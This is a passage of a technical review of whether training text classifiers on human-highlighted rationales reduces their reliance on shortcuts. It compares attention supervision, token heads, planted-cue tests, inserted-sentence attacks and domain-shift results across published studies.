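Attention supervision added 6.0 points with 600 reviews and 2.9 with 1,200. The token head added nothing with 600 reviews and 1.4 points with 1,200. On a question-answering task with up to 2,500 examples, the token head made almost no difference, while attention supervision added 2.3 to 3.6 points.

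The content of the marks seems to matter. As Pruthi and colleagues randomly removed more of the highlights, attention supervision helped less (the correlation between noise and accuracy was −0.72).

The gap between the two methods may be misleading. The formula for attention supervision has an adjustable weight, but the one for the token head just adds the two losses. Since the token loss covers a whole review and the class loss covers one label, the token loss may have dominated. The baseline is also weak. Zaidan and colleagues' linear classifier, trained on 800 of these reviews without any highlights, reached 86.9 percent, which is more than BERT managed with 1,200 reviews and attention supervision. The two studies may have tested on different reviews, but BERT seems to have had trouble finding the relevant passages in long texts, and marks would clearly help with that. These experiments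 don't test whether the marks weakened a shortcut.

A token head can do better with more data. In another experiment, Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT to imitate a second model's predictions, using that model's marks instead of people's. The best marks raised accuracy from 93.6 to 96.0 percent with a token head and 4,000 texts, and from 91.5 to 93.9 percent with attention supervision and 1,000 texts. Random marks brought no significant gain with either method.

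Kamp and colleagues' uneven results across four language models are a further reason for caution about attention supervision.

### Attention supervision on hate speech

HateXplain allows a closer look at one shortcut, the tendency to treat the name of a group as a sign of hate. Mathew and colleagues measured it with three scores. Each is the probability that the classifier rates a random toxic post (hateful or offensive) as more toxic than a random normal one, and they differ in which posts mention the group:

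- For the subgroup score, both posts mention it.
- For BPSN, only the normal post does. A low score means that the classifier raises false alarms about harmless mentions.
- For BNSP, only the toxic post does. A low score means that the classifier misses hate directed at the group.

A classifier that relies on group names should do badly on BPSN but well on BNSP, because a group name raises the toxicity score of any post that contains it.

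Mathew and colleagues trained attention with a cross-entropy loss against the annotators' averaged marks. For BERT, this raised macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes, from 0.674 to 0.687. It also raised two fairness scores, BPSN from 0.709 to 0.745 and the subgroup score from 0.762 to 0.807. But BERT's token F1 against the human marks fell from 0.497 to 0.411, whereas the same kind of training raised token F1 from 0.369 to 0.506 in a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text word by word. Since BERT became fairer while its attention matched the human marks less closely, the marks may not have worked as intended.

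Some later work has varied the target. *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT* (2022) compared the average of the annotators' marks with their intersection and union. The intersection improved agreement the most, whereas the union did best in Tsukamoto and Li's tests of joint training. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) keeps the original.

#### Supervised Rational Attention

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues achieved much closer agreement in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. Their method, Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), trains the marker's attention in one head of BERT's layer 8. Where *a* is the attention and *r* the majority mask, the loss is:

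total loss = class loss + α · mean of (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

They left normal posts out of the second term and set α to 10. Attention weights that sum to 1 can't match a mask with several 1s, so this term can't reach zero for most posts. It is still lowest when the marked tokens share all the attention equally, so the mismatch probably does little harm.

They scored the result by comparing the most attended tokens with the human marks. The IoU F1 in the table is roughly the share of texts in which those tokens and the marks overlap by more than half. The first two columns of figures are their main comparison, which uses published results for plain BERT. The last two come from their own runs with different values of α.

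| Measure | Published BERT | SRA, main result | Own run, α = 0 | Own run, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.674 | 0.682 | 0.671 | 0.683 |
| IoU F1 | 0.130 | 0.539 | 0.019 | 0.537 |
| Subgroup score | 0.762 | 0.714 | 0.717 | 0.712 |
| BPSN (false alarms) | 0.709 | 0.718 | 0.717 | 0.721 |
| BNSP (missed hate) | 0.757 | 0.835 | 0.817 | 0.819 |

Eilertsen and colleagues' own runs don't support the trade-off they see in their main comparison, where SRA gets worse at separating toxic from normal posts about the same group but misses less hate directed at groups. With α = 0, which is plain BERT in their set-up, the subgroup score was already 0.717 and BNSP was already 0.817, so most of the apparent effect on fairness must come from other differences between their set-up and the published one. Supervision itself changed BPSN, the score that bears most directly on the group-name shortcut,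 by 0.004.

The improvement in agreement is larger than it appears in the main comparison, because IoU F1 starts from 0.019. But it seems to have been very easy to achieve. A weight of α = 0.05 was enough to raise IoU F1 to 0.397, and when Eilertsen and colleagues trained each of the 12 heads in layer 8 in turn, all of them reached between 0.528 and 0.551. If any of these heads can learn to copy the annotators with almost no effect on classification, the prediction probably doesn't depend much on what that head does.

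The deletion test supports the same conclusion. Removing the most attended words lowered the predicted probability by 0.417 for SRA and by 0.447 for the published BERT. The words SRA attended to most matched the human marks much more closely than BERT's did, but they were no more important to the prediction.

One of their examples also shows that attention reveals little about how a model uses a word. In a friendly post containing a reclaimed slur, SRA put 99 percent of the supervised head's attention on the slur's two fragments, yet correctly labelled the post as not offensive. They present this as a success, but the attention would have looked the same if the model had treated the slur as proof of hate.

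They repeated the experiment on Portuguese Instagram comments from HateBRXplain. IoU F1 rose from zero to about 0.7, and macro F1 stayed between 0.90 and 0.92. Fairness was less well preserved there. The subgroup score was 0.920 with α = 0.05 but 0.869 with α = 20.

#### Moral rationales

*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (Vargas, Trager and colleagues, 2026) extended SRA to a different kind of mark. In the same 7,000 Portuguese comments, experts marked the words that express a moral judgement, such as an accusation of cheating or betrayal. The hope was that moral judgements depend less on particular slurs than ordinary hate-speech marks do, and so offer fewer shortcuts.

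With a Portuguese BERT, accuracy rose from 90.3 to 91.1 percent, a difference of six comments on a test set of 700. IoU F1 rose from 0.761 to 0.836. All three fairness scores fell slightly, with BNSP dropping from 0.937 to 0.920. Vargas and colleagues describe fairness as stable, which seems right for differences this small. They didn't test the model on comments in which familiar slurs would mislead it, so whether moral marks reduce reliance on such words remains unknown.

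### Whether the model relies on the marked words

All these studies measured agreement with the same attention weights they had trained. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, checked whether other ways of scoring the tokens agree. If a classifier has learned to rely on the marked words, any reasonable attribution method should show it.

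They trained a BERT-like model on film-review sentences with an absolute-error loss. Besides top-layer attention, they used methods that trace information through the whole network. The simplest of these, attention rollout, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. ALTI and DecompX also take into account the vectors that the attention weights mix.

They also trained the model in two ways. Joint training adds the explanation loss to the class loss, as in the studies above. Constrained training minimises the class loss while keeping the explanation loss close to the lowest value the model can reach.

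In the table, agreement is the percentage chance that a marked token scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores would get 50. The last two columns give macro F1 for classification. All figures are averages over 15 runs.

| Training | Agreement: top-layer attention | Agreement: ALTI | Agreement: DecompX | F1, same source | F1, full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels only | 35.6 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
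| Joint, top-layer attention | 78.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 |
| Constrained, top-layer attention | 87.6 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 |
| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| Constrained, input × gradient | 63.9 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 |

Joint training on top-layer attention raised its agreement from 35.6 to 78.6, but ALTI's agreement rose by only 5.5 points and DecompX's barely changed. Even training that raised top-layer attention's agreement to 87.6 left DecompX's slightly below its starting value.

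Joint training on rollout barely changed any of the results, including the result for rollout itself, which went from 27.9 to 28.7. Ferreira and colleagues had tuned the settings for classification, which favoured models that did little to reduce the explanation loss. Giving that loss a larger weight reduced it but raised the classification loss.

Only constrained training on a whole-network score changed what the model relied on. Training on rollout raised the DecompX score to 81.3, although DecompX wasn't used in training. However, F1 fell by 3.3 points on the training source, 1.4 on full film reviews and about two on each of three other sets of reviews. Training on input × gradient did worse still, and only about one run in three lowered both losses.

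#### Why greater reliance on the marks lowered accuracy

Constrained training loses accuracy if the marks leave out something the classifier needs, and these marks may well have. The rationales for these sentences came from a heuristic, not from annotators highlighting evidence for the label. The constraint was also extreme, since it held the model close to the best agreement it could reach. A milder constraint might reduce accuracy less, and Ferreira and colleagues leave open how much agreement is desirable.

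There may also have been little to gain. Ravuru and Srivastava found no word in film reviews that BERT depended on as a shortcut. If the unmarked words in this dataset are mostly harmless or useful, a model that ignores them loses information without any benefit. The result is therefore stronger evidence about sentiment classification than about tasks with a known, powerful shortcut.

Joint training on attention still helped slightly on new sources. On full film reviews, F1 rose by 2.1 points and varied less between runs, mainly because fewer runs turned out badly. Greater reliance on the marked words probably didn't cause this, since results from the other attribution methods barely changed. The extra loss may instead have made training more stable. Training on randomly chosen tokens would help settle this, and Herrewijnen and colleagues have run such a control. Agreement with human marks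 also didn't predict which runs would do best on new sources, so a developer can't use it to choose between trained models.

### How a shortcut can pass through marked positions

Top-layer attention can match the marks perfectly while the shortcut still affects the prediction, because attention applies to positions rather than words. Earlier layers have already mixed the vectors, so the top-layer vector at the position of "dull" also contains information from the rest of the review, including any shortcut.

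Take two layers and a review that contains "dull plot" and "lukewarm". In the lower layer, the vectors at "dull" and "plot" each keep 60 percent of their own content and take 40 percent from "lukewarm". In the top layer, the marker's attention is 0.5 on "dull" and 0.5 on "plot". This matches the mask exactly, so the explanation loss is zero. Multiplying through both layers gives the share that each word contributes:

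dull: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

plot: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

lukewarm: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4

"Lukewarm" contributes more than either marked word, although the top layer gives it no attention at all.

Information can also reach the marker through earlier layers. Each layer adds its mix to the marker's existing vector, so that vector may already contain the reviewer's verdict, or the shortcut, several layers before the top. Top-layer attention then affects only what that layer adds. SRA also leaves the other 11 heads of the supervised layer unsupervised.

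Ferreira and colleagues describe the model as hiding its computation in the lower layers, and their layer-by-layer scores fit this description, since joint training on attention raised agreement only at the top. This requires no intent, because adjusting attention at the top lowers the explanation loss with little effect on the class loss, while removing the shortcut from every layer would raise the class loss. A loss on rollout prevents training from adjusting only the top, because it depends on the product of the layers' weights. In the example, this loss would take the 0.4 into account.

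Zaidan and colleagues' linear classifier had no lower layers, so each word affected the output only through its weight. Constraining the weights therefore constrained what the classifier used.

### What this implies for a token head

A model with a supervised token head can rely on the shortcut at least as easily as one with supervised attention. The model uses its attention weights to compute the class, even if it can work around them, but it does not use the token head's output.

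Ferreira and colleagues didn't test token heads, and training one might still shift the shared encoder's features in a helpful direction, as in the best case of the two-feature model. But their results show that a good score on the trained output is not evidence of such a shift. A developer who adds a token head should score the tokens with a method that wasn't used in training, such as DecompX, and compare the result with the same classifier trained without marks. If the marked words affect the predicted class no more than they do in that classifier, the token head has only learned to predict the annotators' marks, and the classifier may still be using the shortcut.

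## Tests with planted cues, inserted text and new domains

Attribution scores only estimate what a classifier uses, and the methods often disagree. A more direct check is to change the text and see what happens to the predictions. Researchers have mostly done this in the following ways:

| Test | What changes | What a classifier without the shortcut would do |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cue | Researchers add a cue that matches the label in training, then remove or reverse it in the test | Score the same whether the cue is present, absent or reversed |
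| Inserted text | Researchers add a misleading sentence to each test text | Keep its prediction, and leave the sentence out of its rationale |
| New domain | The test texts come from a different source | Lose less accuracy than a classifier that uses the shortcut |

Results from planted cues are the easiest to interpret, because the researchers know exactly what the shortcut is. Results from a new domain are the least clear, because the new texts may be harder and accuracy on them can improve for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

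### Planted punctuation

In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted a punctuation cue in the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had annotated. They altered 25, 50 or 75 percent of 500 training reviews. In the altered positive reviews, they replaced every full stop and question mark with an exclamation mark. In the altered negative reviews, they replaced every full stop and exclamation mark with a question mark.

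They then tested on reviews with the same cue, on unaltered reviews, and on reviews with the cue reversed, so that positive reviews were full of question marks. A classifier that relies entirely on the planted punctuation would be right every time on the first set, do no better than chance on the second, and be wrong every time on the third.

Some classifiers trained on class labels alone. Others also had attention supervision, either on the human rationales or on random tokens. For the random-token control, Herrewijnen and colleagues picked as many tokens in each review as the annotator had marked, avoiding the marked tokens where possible and always avoiding exclamation and question marks. Supervision on random tokens therefore also draws attention away from the planted cue, but not towards the evidence.

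The table gives F1 averaged over three runs. The loss is squared error for BERT and absolute error for DeBERTa, a later encoder that computes attention differently. With the cue intact, every classifier in the table scored at least 0.95.

| Model and supervision | 25% altered: plain test | 25%: reversed | 50%: plain test | 50%: reversed | 75%: plain test | 75%: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
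| BERT, none | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| BERT, random tokens | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| BERT, human rationales | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| DeBERTa, none | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| DeBERTa, random tokens | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa, human rationales | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

With 75 percent of the reviews altered, BERT trained without rationales had an F1 of 0.55 on unaltered reviews, barely better than guessing. Human rationales raised its F1 to 0.83, while random tokens raised it only to 0.57. But when the cue was reversed, even the BERT trained on human rationales got almost every review wrong.

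Both can be true in the two-feature model. Suppose that the sentiment words add 2 to the log-odds of the correct class, and that the planted punctuation adds 5 when it matches the label and subtracts 5 when it doesn't. The log-odds are then 7 with the cue, 2 without it and −3 with the cue reversed, so the correct class gets a probability of 0.999, 0.88 or 0.05. BERT can do well on unaltered reviews if it learns something from the sentiment words, but to do well on reversed ones it has to give those words more weight than the punctuation. The human rationales seem to have increased the weight of the sentiment words, but not above that of the punctuation.

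Part of the gain may also have come from the human rationales helping BERT learn sentiment from few reviews, which they might have done without any planted cue. With 75 percent of the reviews altered, only 125 remain in which BERT has to use anything other than the planted punctuation. Attention supervision tends to help most when data are scarce, and Herrewijnen and colleagues found the largest gains on ordinary data with 100 or 200 training texts. Comparing the result with a BERT trained on 125 unaltered reviews would show how much of the gain this effect accounts for.

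With 75 percent altered, human rationales gave BERT a higher F1 on unaltered reviews than random tokens did for four of the five losses, by 5 to 35 points. The exception was the order loss, where random tokens scored 0.77 and human rationales 0.76. The 35-point gap overstates the benefit of human rationales, because random tokens lowered BERT's F1 to 0.43 in that case, well below its score without rationale supervision.

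DeBERTa relied less on the cue to begin with. With 75 percent altered, it still scored 0.88 on unaltered reviews without any supervision. On reversed reviews, human rationales raised its F1 from 0.05 to 0.37, but random tokens raised it to 0.20, so nearly half of the gain didn't depend on what the annotators had marked. With the squared-error loss, DeBERTa's results for human and random tokens are identical in all nine comparisons, which looks like a mistake. The order loss raised F1 on reversed reviews to 0.45 but lowered it on unaltered reviews from 0.88 to 0.69. A classifier that has learned nothing scores about 0.5 on every test, so both changes may just mean that some of the runs failed. Herrewijnen and colleagues did report that DeBERTa had trouble converging with this loss.

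They also varied the weight on the attention loss, with half of the training reviews altered. With human rationales, higher weights improved the results on reversed reviews. But developers usually tune the weight on held-out data where the shortcut still works, so they wouldn't normally find these higher weights.

### Random tokens on ordinary data

Random tokens did much better without a planted cue. Herrewijnen and colleagues also trained classifiers on unaltered film reviews, short film-review sentences, HateXplain and a stance dataset, where the task is to tell whether a text is for or against something. Attention supervision often improved results on test data from both the same sources and new ones, and results on new sources improved for every dataset except HateXplain. However, random tokens often improved results about as much as human rationales did.

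This is a problem for much of the earlier evidence. If training on random tokens would improve a classifier's performance on new data as much as training on human rationales does, the improvement doesn't come from the annotators' choices and isn't evidence that the classifier has learned better reasons.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suspected that the extra loss from attention supervision works like noise, which makes it harder to memorise the training data. To test this, they shuffled the class labels so that the models could fit them only by memorising. Without attention supervision, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. With supervision, neither model converged, and the loss curves looked much alike whether the supervision used human-marked or random tokens. A loss that only spreads attention evenly over the text did about as well as no supervision,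 so the benefit seems to come from having to match an arbitrary target in each text.

The results with shuffled labels show that attention supervision can slow memorisation regardless of which tokens are marked, and a study without a random-token control can't rule out this effect. They don't prove that noise explains the gains on correctly labelled data.

#### Why SHAP missed the change

Herrewijnen and colleagues also scored the tokens in 100 reviews with SHAP, a method that estimates each token's contribution by comparing predictions with and without it, in many combinations with other tokens. Training on human rationales changed the attention weights but didn't make the SHAP scores agree better with the human marks, even in the planted-cue experiment, where the predictions had clearly changed.

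That fits Ferreira and colleagues' finding that most attribution methods barely detect the effect of attention supervision. But the measure of agreement, the chance that a marked token scores higher than an unmarked one, may also have been too coarse. If one in 20 unmarked tokens is a planted punctuation mark, moving every planted mark from the top of the ranking to the bottom raises this chance by only 5 percentage points. A developer who suspects a shortcut should check the scores of its tokens, or reverse its link to the label in the test data and count the errors.

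### The missing test of a token head

No published study seems to have planted a cue in text and then trained a token head beside an ordinary classifier. Chang and colleagues, for example, planted punctuation that misled a selector, but they trained that selector without human marks. This is a serious gap, because the experiment would be easy. Herrewijnen and colleagues' altered reviews already come with gold rationales, so a researcher would only have to replace the attention loss with a token loss.

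The results for attention supervision don't necessarily hold for a token head. A token head would probably do less to reduce the classifier's reliance on the punctuation cue, because the class prediction doesn't use its output. Training it might still reduce that reliance somewhat by changing the shared encoder.

An image study gives some idea of how a planted-cue test can separate methods that look alike on paper. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) trained classifiers on simple drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, and cats, which had round ones. The human marks covered a corner or a curve of the head. The test pictures showed only the head shape, so a classifier that had learned anything else about the drawings had nothing to go on. The table gives accuracy for balanced training sets, averaged over 30 models:

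| Training | 50 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels only | 58.7% | 62.3% | 84.6% |
| Labels and a gradient-based penalty | 61.6% | 60.6% | 82.2% |
| Tao and Shokri's method | 77.2% | 81.3% | 91.6% |

The gradient-based penalty is a form of explanation regularisation, and on average it did no better than the labels alone. Tao and Shokri argue that the penalty and the label loss can pull the weights in opposite directions and cancel out. Their own method alternates between the losses, training first on the labels and then training one layer in the middle of the network so that the features of the whole image resemble those of the marked region alone. The prediction has to pass through this layer, so it works rather like the gate in the two-feature model. A token head has no such layer. The results may also not carry over to film reviews, because they come from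 drawings of foxes and a different kind of network.

### Inserted sentences

Chen, He and colleagues tested a method closely related to the token head, using misleading text instead of a planted cue. They added one sentence to the beginning or end of each test text and did not change the training data. Unlike the synonym swaps others had used against AT-BMC, this leaves the original evidence in place, so a classifier only has to ignore the added sentence.

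On FEVER, the attack sentence resembles evidence because it is the claim rewritten with different names and with some words replaced by their opposites. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", the inserted sentence was "Jason Bourne was unmarried", which is not about Jennifer Lopez. A classifier that looks for any sentence worded like the claim might still label the passage as refuting it. Inserting random words or an unrelated Wikipedia sentence lowered scores by only 1 or 2 points.

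Chen and colleagues compared plain BERT with a pipeline, in which one BERT selects sentences and another predicts the class from them. They trained each with and without human marks. For plain BERT, they added the marks through an extra output layer on the shared encoder. This is the same design as a token head, except that on these datasets it labels whole sentences. The attacked scores are averages over insertion at the beginning and at the end:

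| Model | FEVER, original | FEVER, attacked | MultiRC, original | MultiRC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 90.7% | 77.9% | 70.7% | 63.0% |
| BERT with a sentence head | 91.9% | 77.1% | 71.5% | 64.0% |
| Pipeline without human marks | 87.8% | 82.6% | 65.4% | 63.6% |
| Pipeline with human marks | 90.2% | 81.4% | 68.7% | 63.7% |

The sentence head gave essentially no protection. It raised accuracy by about a point on the original texts, but on the attacked texts its accuracy was 0.8 points lower than plain BERT's on FEVER and 1.0 point higher on MultiRC. This is the closest available evidence on joint training, and we would expect this result if the class head can ignore the sentence head's output.

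The pipelines resisted the attack on FEVER better than plain BERT did. However, Chen and colleagues emphasise that training on human marks made the pipelines less robust, increasing the drop in accuracy under attack from 5.2 to 8.8 points on FEVER and from 1.8 to 5.0 points on MultiRC.

This conclusion depends heavily on measuring the drop in accuracy rather than the accuracy under attack. The pipeline with human marks was more accurate before the attack, and the two were almost level under attack, 1.2 points apart on FEVER and 0.1 on MultiRC. It would be fairer to say that the attack removed the gain from the marks. On FEVER, the pipeline with human marks would have the higher average accuracy unless attackers had altered more than two thirds of the texts.

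#### Why the marks did not help

To see why, Chen and colleagues checked which sentences each pipeline selected on FEVER when the attack sentence was inserted at the start of the passage. Without human marks, the selector picked the real evidence in 66 percent of cases and the inserted sentence in 56 percent. With human marks, both figures rose to 88 percent.

So training on human marks made the selector much better at finding sentences that look like evidence but didn't help it distinguish real evidence from imitations. In an ordinary passage, a sentence that closely resembles the claim is usually the evidence, so the selector can use resemblance as a shortcut. Human marks can't correct this unless some training passages contain convincing sentences that the annotator rejected.

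The pipeline with human marks was right 92.4 percent of the time when it selected only the real evidence, 85.5 percent when it selected both the evidence and the inserted sentence, and 74.1 percent when it selected only the inserted sentence.

The same weakness shows up in pipelines trained on beer and hotel reviews without human marks. Inserting a sentence such as "The tea looks horrible" into a positive beer review lowered plain BERT's accuracy from 93.8 to 59.5 percent, but lowered the accuracy of the pipeline from the table only to 88.0. On hotel reviews, where the task was to judge cleanliness, the pipeline's accuracy fell from 94.0 to 59.3 percent, much further than plain BERT's. When the inserted sentence was about somebody's car, the pipeline's selector picked "dirty" or "clean" 98.5 percent of the time, but picked "old" or "new" in the same sentence only half of the time. A selector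 can exclude a misleading sentence only if it has learned to recognize what the sentence is about, and this one seems to have learned a list of cleanliness words instead.

### Training on decoys

If the selector fails because it never had to reject anything convincing in training, the obvious remedy is to add text that it should reject. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and added a loss for selecting them. This requires no annotator, because the inserted sentences are already known not to be evidence.

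The table shows what this did to the pipelines on FEVER. The selection figures are again for attacks at the start of the passage.

| Pipeline | Selected the real evidence | Selected the inserted sentence | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without human marks | 66% | 56% | 87.8% | 82.6% |
| With human marks | 88% | 88% | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Without human marks, with decoys | 71% | 9% | 87.6% | 87.0% |
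| With human marks, with decoys | 89% | 30% | 90.0% | 86.1% |

Decoys made the selector much less likely to choose inserted sentences, without making it any worse at finding the evidence. They reduced accuracy on the original texts by at most 0.2 points. On MultiRC, the pipeline with human marks gained 1.6 points on the original texts and 2.0 on the attacked ones.

It is a little surprising that random Wikipedia sentences prepared the selector for sentences written to resemble the claim. Perhaps it learned to reject sentences that don't fit the rest of the passage, since a remark about Jason Bourne is as out of place in an article on Jennifer Lopez as a random Wikipedia sentence would be. If that is the reason, the selector might fail to reject an attack sentence more often when it is about Lopez herself.

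The decoys helped the sentence head much less. On FEVER, they raised its accuracy under attack by 1.6 points, from 77.1 to 78.7 percent, compared with 4.7 points for the pipeline with human marks. On MultiRC, they raised accuracy under attack by 0.8 points but lowered accuracy on the original texts by 2.2. These results support the condition that the prediction must depend on the selection, because leaving a sentence out of the rationale hides it from the predictor only in a pipeline.

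On FEVER, the pipeline trained on decoys without human marks was the most accurate under attack, by 0.9 points. Adding human marks raised accuracy on the original texts by 2.4 points but didn't improve robustness beyond what the decoys had achieved. Chen and colleagues didn't report how plain BERT performs after training on passages with inserted decoys, which would have shown whether a selector is needed.

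### Insertions that change only the rationale

An attack can also change the explanation without changing the prediction. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) searched for short strings of words that make a selector choose a different rationale while the predictor still gives the same class. They inserted five strings of five tokens each into texts of up to 256 tokens. An ideal selector would choose the same words as before the insertion.

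The tests covered five selector-predictor models on five datasets, with two kinds of encoder, and with and without training on human rationales. All of the models were vulnerable to the attack. After it, they tended to drop words they had selected before and choose inserted nonsense, punctuation or irrelevant passages instead. For one model on beer reviews, 57 percent of the affected texts had rationales full of commas, full stops and other meaningless tokens.

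Training on human rationales didn't prevent this. It brought the selections closer to the human marks before the attack, but the attack then moved them further. As with the accuracy drops, some of this is because the supervised models had more agreement to lose. Zhang and colleagues suggest it is also because a selector trained on human marks has more informative gradients, which help the search program find effective words. Adversarial training, using the altered film reviews and MultiRC passages from the AT-BMC work, made no significant difference either.

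The result matters for shortcuts because the predictor in these models receives only the selected tokens. If the predicted class stays the same when the selection shifts towards punctuation and nonsense, the predictor may be relying on something other than the evidence, such as a code in the selection. But Zhang and colleagues measured the rationales only for texts whose predicted class stayed the same, and many of those rationales probably still contained some real evidence. Their search also needs full access to the model's gradients, and about a tenth of the longest texts would be gibberish that any reader would notice. So the study shows how unstable rationales can be in the worst case, and ordinary text would disrupt them much less.

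### New sources of text

A deployed classifier can be given unfamiliar text even when nobody has inserted anything. In *ER-Test*, Joshi and colleagues trained a BERT-like model on film-review sentences and tested it on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and full-length film reviews. In a second experiment, they trained on e-SNLI and tested on MNLI, whose sentence pairs come from a wider range of writing.

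The best loss for sentiment, absolute error on input × gradient scores, raised accuracy from 90.7 to 92.0 percent on Amazon reviews and from 92.1 to 94.6 percent on Yelp reviews. On MNLI, the same loss raised macro F1 from 46.2 to 52.4, and the order loss raised it to 55.3. But the order loss did worse than no supervision on all three new sets of reviews, so the best loss for one task may not help on the other.

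These are some of the largest improvements in this literature, but they rest on three runs each, and the MNLI scores varied by about 4 points between runs. The baseline MNLI score was also low. In another study, a BERT trained on similar sentence pairs reached 72 percent accuracy on MNLI without rationales. The measures differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that rationale supervision may have been helping an undertrained model. The main comparisons also lack a random-token control, so noise could account for some of the gains.

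Contrast sets test more directly for shortcuts. They consist of texts that people have edited slightly to change their meaning, such as by changing "a great director" to "an awful director". A classifier that uses the right words should do as well on the edited texts as on the originals. For sentiment, the unsupervised model dropped by 3.3 points, from 88.4 to 85.1 percent, and the model with the absolute-error loss dropped by 1.3, from 91.1 to 89.8. On sentence pairs, the unsupervised model dropped by 2.4 points and the model with the absolute-error loss by 0.4. These differences favor the absolute-error loss, but they are about the size of the variation between runs.

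Functional tests use short artificial sentences to test one ability at a time. Supervision generally lowered failure rates in tests of vocabulary, negation and typing errors, but not in tests of names, where "Nolan is a great director" becomes "Rajeev is a great director" and the label stays the same. Of the four kinds, the name tests come closest to testing for a shortcut, because a person's name might go with a label in the training data without being a reason for it.

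Joshi and colleagues also replaced the human rationales with marks on every word that appeared in two published lists of sentiment words. On new sources, the results were at least as good as with human rationales, for example 94.1 percent against 93.3 on Yelp and 95.8 against 94.8 on full film reviews. Much of the gain on new reviews therefore doesn't seem to require anyone to read the training texts. A word list transfers well because it isn't specific to one set of reviews, but it doesn't account for context, and the word-list marks did worse than human rationales on the contrast sets and functional tests.

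### Half a million sentence pairs

In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) provide the most careful evidence in favour of human marks. They trained BERT on about 550,000 pairs from e-SNLI and repeated each experiment 25 times with different random seeds. Their marks combined the words annotators had highlighted with the words that also appeared in the annotators' written explanations. They supervised three of the 12 attention heads in the last layer, after finding that this worked better than supervising all 12.

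SNLI-hard contains the test pairs that a classifier gets wrong when given only the second sentence. HANS contains pairs in which simple patterns such as word overlap lead to the wrong answer, and ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to fool existing models.

| Test set | BERT | BERT with supervised attention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77% | 90.17% | +0.40 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36% | 80.15% | +0.79 |
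| MNLI, matched | 72.28% | 73.19% | +0.91 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 72.52% | 73.36% | +0.84 |
| HANS | 56.83% | 58.42% | +1.59 |
| ANLI | 31.81% | 31.41% | −0.40 |

Most of these small gains are statistically significant because there were so many runs. The gain on HANS is less certain because it is no longer significant after correcting for tests on seven datasets. On ANLI, both models did slightly worse than random guessing among the three classes.

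Stacey and colleagues also ran a version of the random-token control. They shuffled the target weights among the words of each sentence, which kept the supervision equally strong but applied it to arbitrary words. Accuracy fell below that of unsupervised BERT, to 89.50 percent on SNLI, 78.84 on SNLI-hard and between 71 and 72 on both parts of MNLI. The gains in this study therefore depended on which words people had marked.

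They suggest that supervision works by making BERT read both sentences. A common shortcut on SNLI is to answer from the second sentence alone, and in the last layer of unsupervised BERT, only 23 percent of the marker's attention went to the first sentence and the separator after it. Supervising all 12 heads raised this to 51 percent. Attention to the first sentence also rose in the layer below, which was not directly supervised. But the choice of words must also have mattered, because shuffling the marks within each sentence kept each sentence's target share of attention the same, and the shuffled marks did not help.

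The amount of data may explain why arbitrary marks did harm here when they so often helped in the experiments by Herrewijnen and colleagues. A model that trains on a few hundred texts can easily memorise them, and noise makes that harder. With half a million pairs there is much less overfitting to prevent, so arbitrary marks only interfere with learning. If so, studies on small datasets most need a random-token control, because any extra loss term is likely to help there.

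The gains are also small compared with the problem. BERT scores 10.4 points lower on SNLI-hard than on the full test set without supervision and 10.0 points lower with it, so training on half a million annotated pairs closed about 4 percent of the gap. On HANS, where guessing gives 50 percent, supervised BERT scores only 8 points higher. Ravuru and Srivastava raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.6 points without human annotation. Their program found shortcuts in the training data, and they used these to build balanced groups of training examples. They trained on MNLI, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a method aimed at known shortcuts seems to improve accuracy a good deal more.

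A higher score on familiar data does not reliably predict a higher score on these tests. Stacey and colleagues also rebuilt an earlier system that writes explanations and then predicts from them. It uses four models and has about four times as many parameters as the model trained with attention supervision. It gained 1.0 point on SNLI, more than twice the gain from attention supervision, but it gained nothing on SNLI-hard and lost 0.9 points on MNLI.

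### Free-text rationales and disagreement between tests

Ross, Peters and Marasović trained models to write out a rationale after each label, and in many cases these models became less robust as the amount of data grew. Stacey and colleagues, however, found gains with the full training set. The two methods differ in more than the form of the rationale, so it isn't clear that highlights are the better format.

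The content of the rationales also mattered when they were free text. Ross and colleagues trained models on 1,000 pairs, giving some models rationales that belonged to other pairs. On test pairs that people had edited to change the label, BART-large gained 1.8 points from the correct rationales and lost 2.1 from the shuffled ones. This doesn't fully fit the idea that noise helps when data are scarce. Perhaps learning to write a false explanation disrupts a model more than learning to attend to an arbitrary word.

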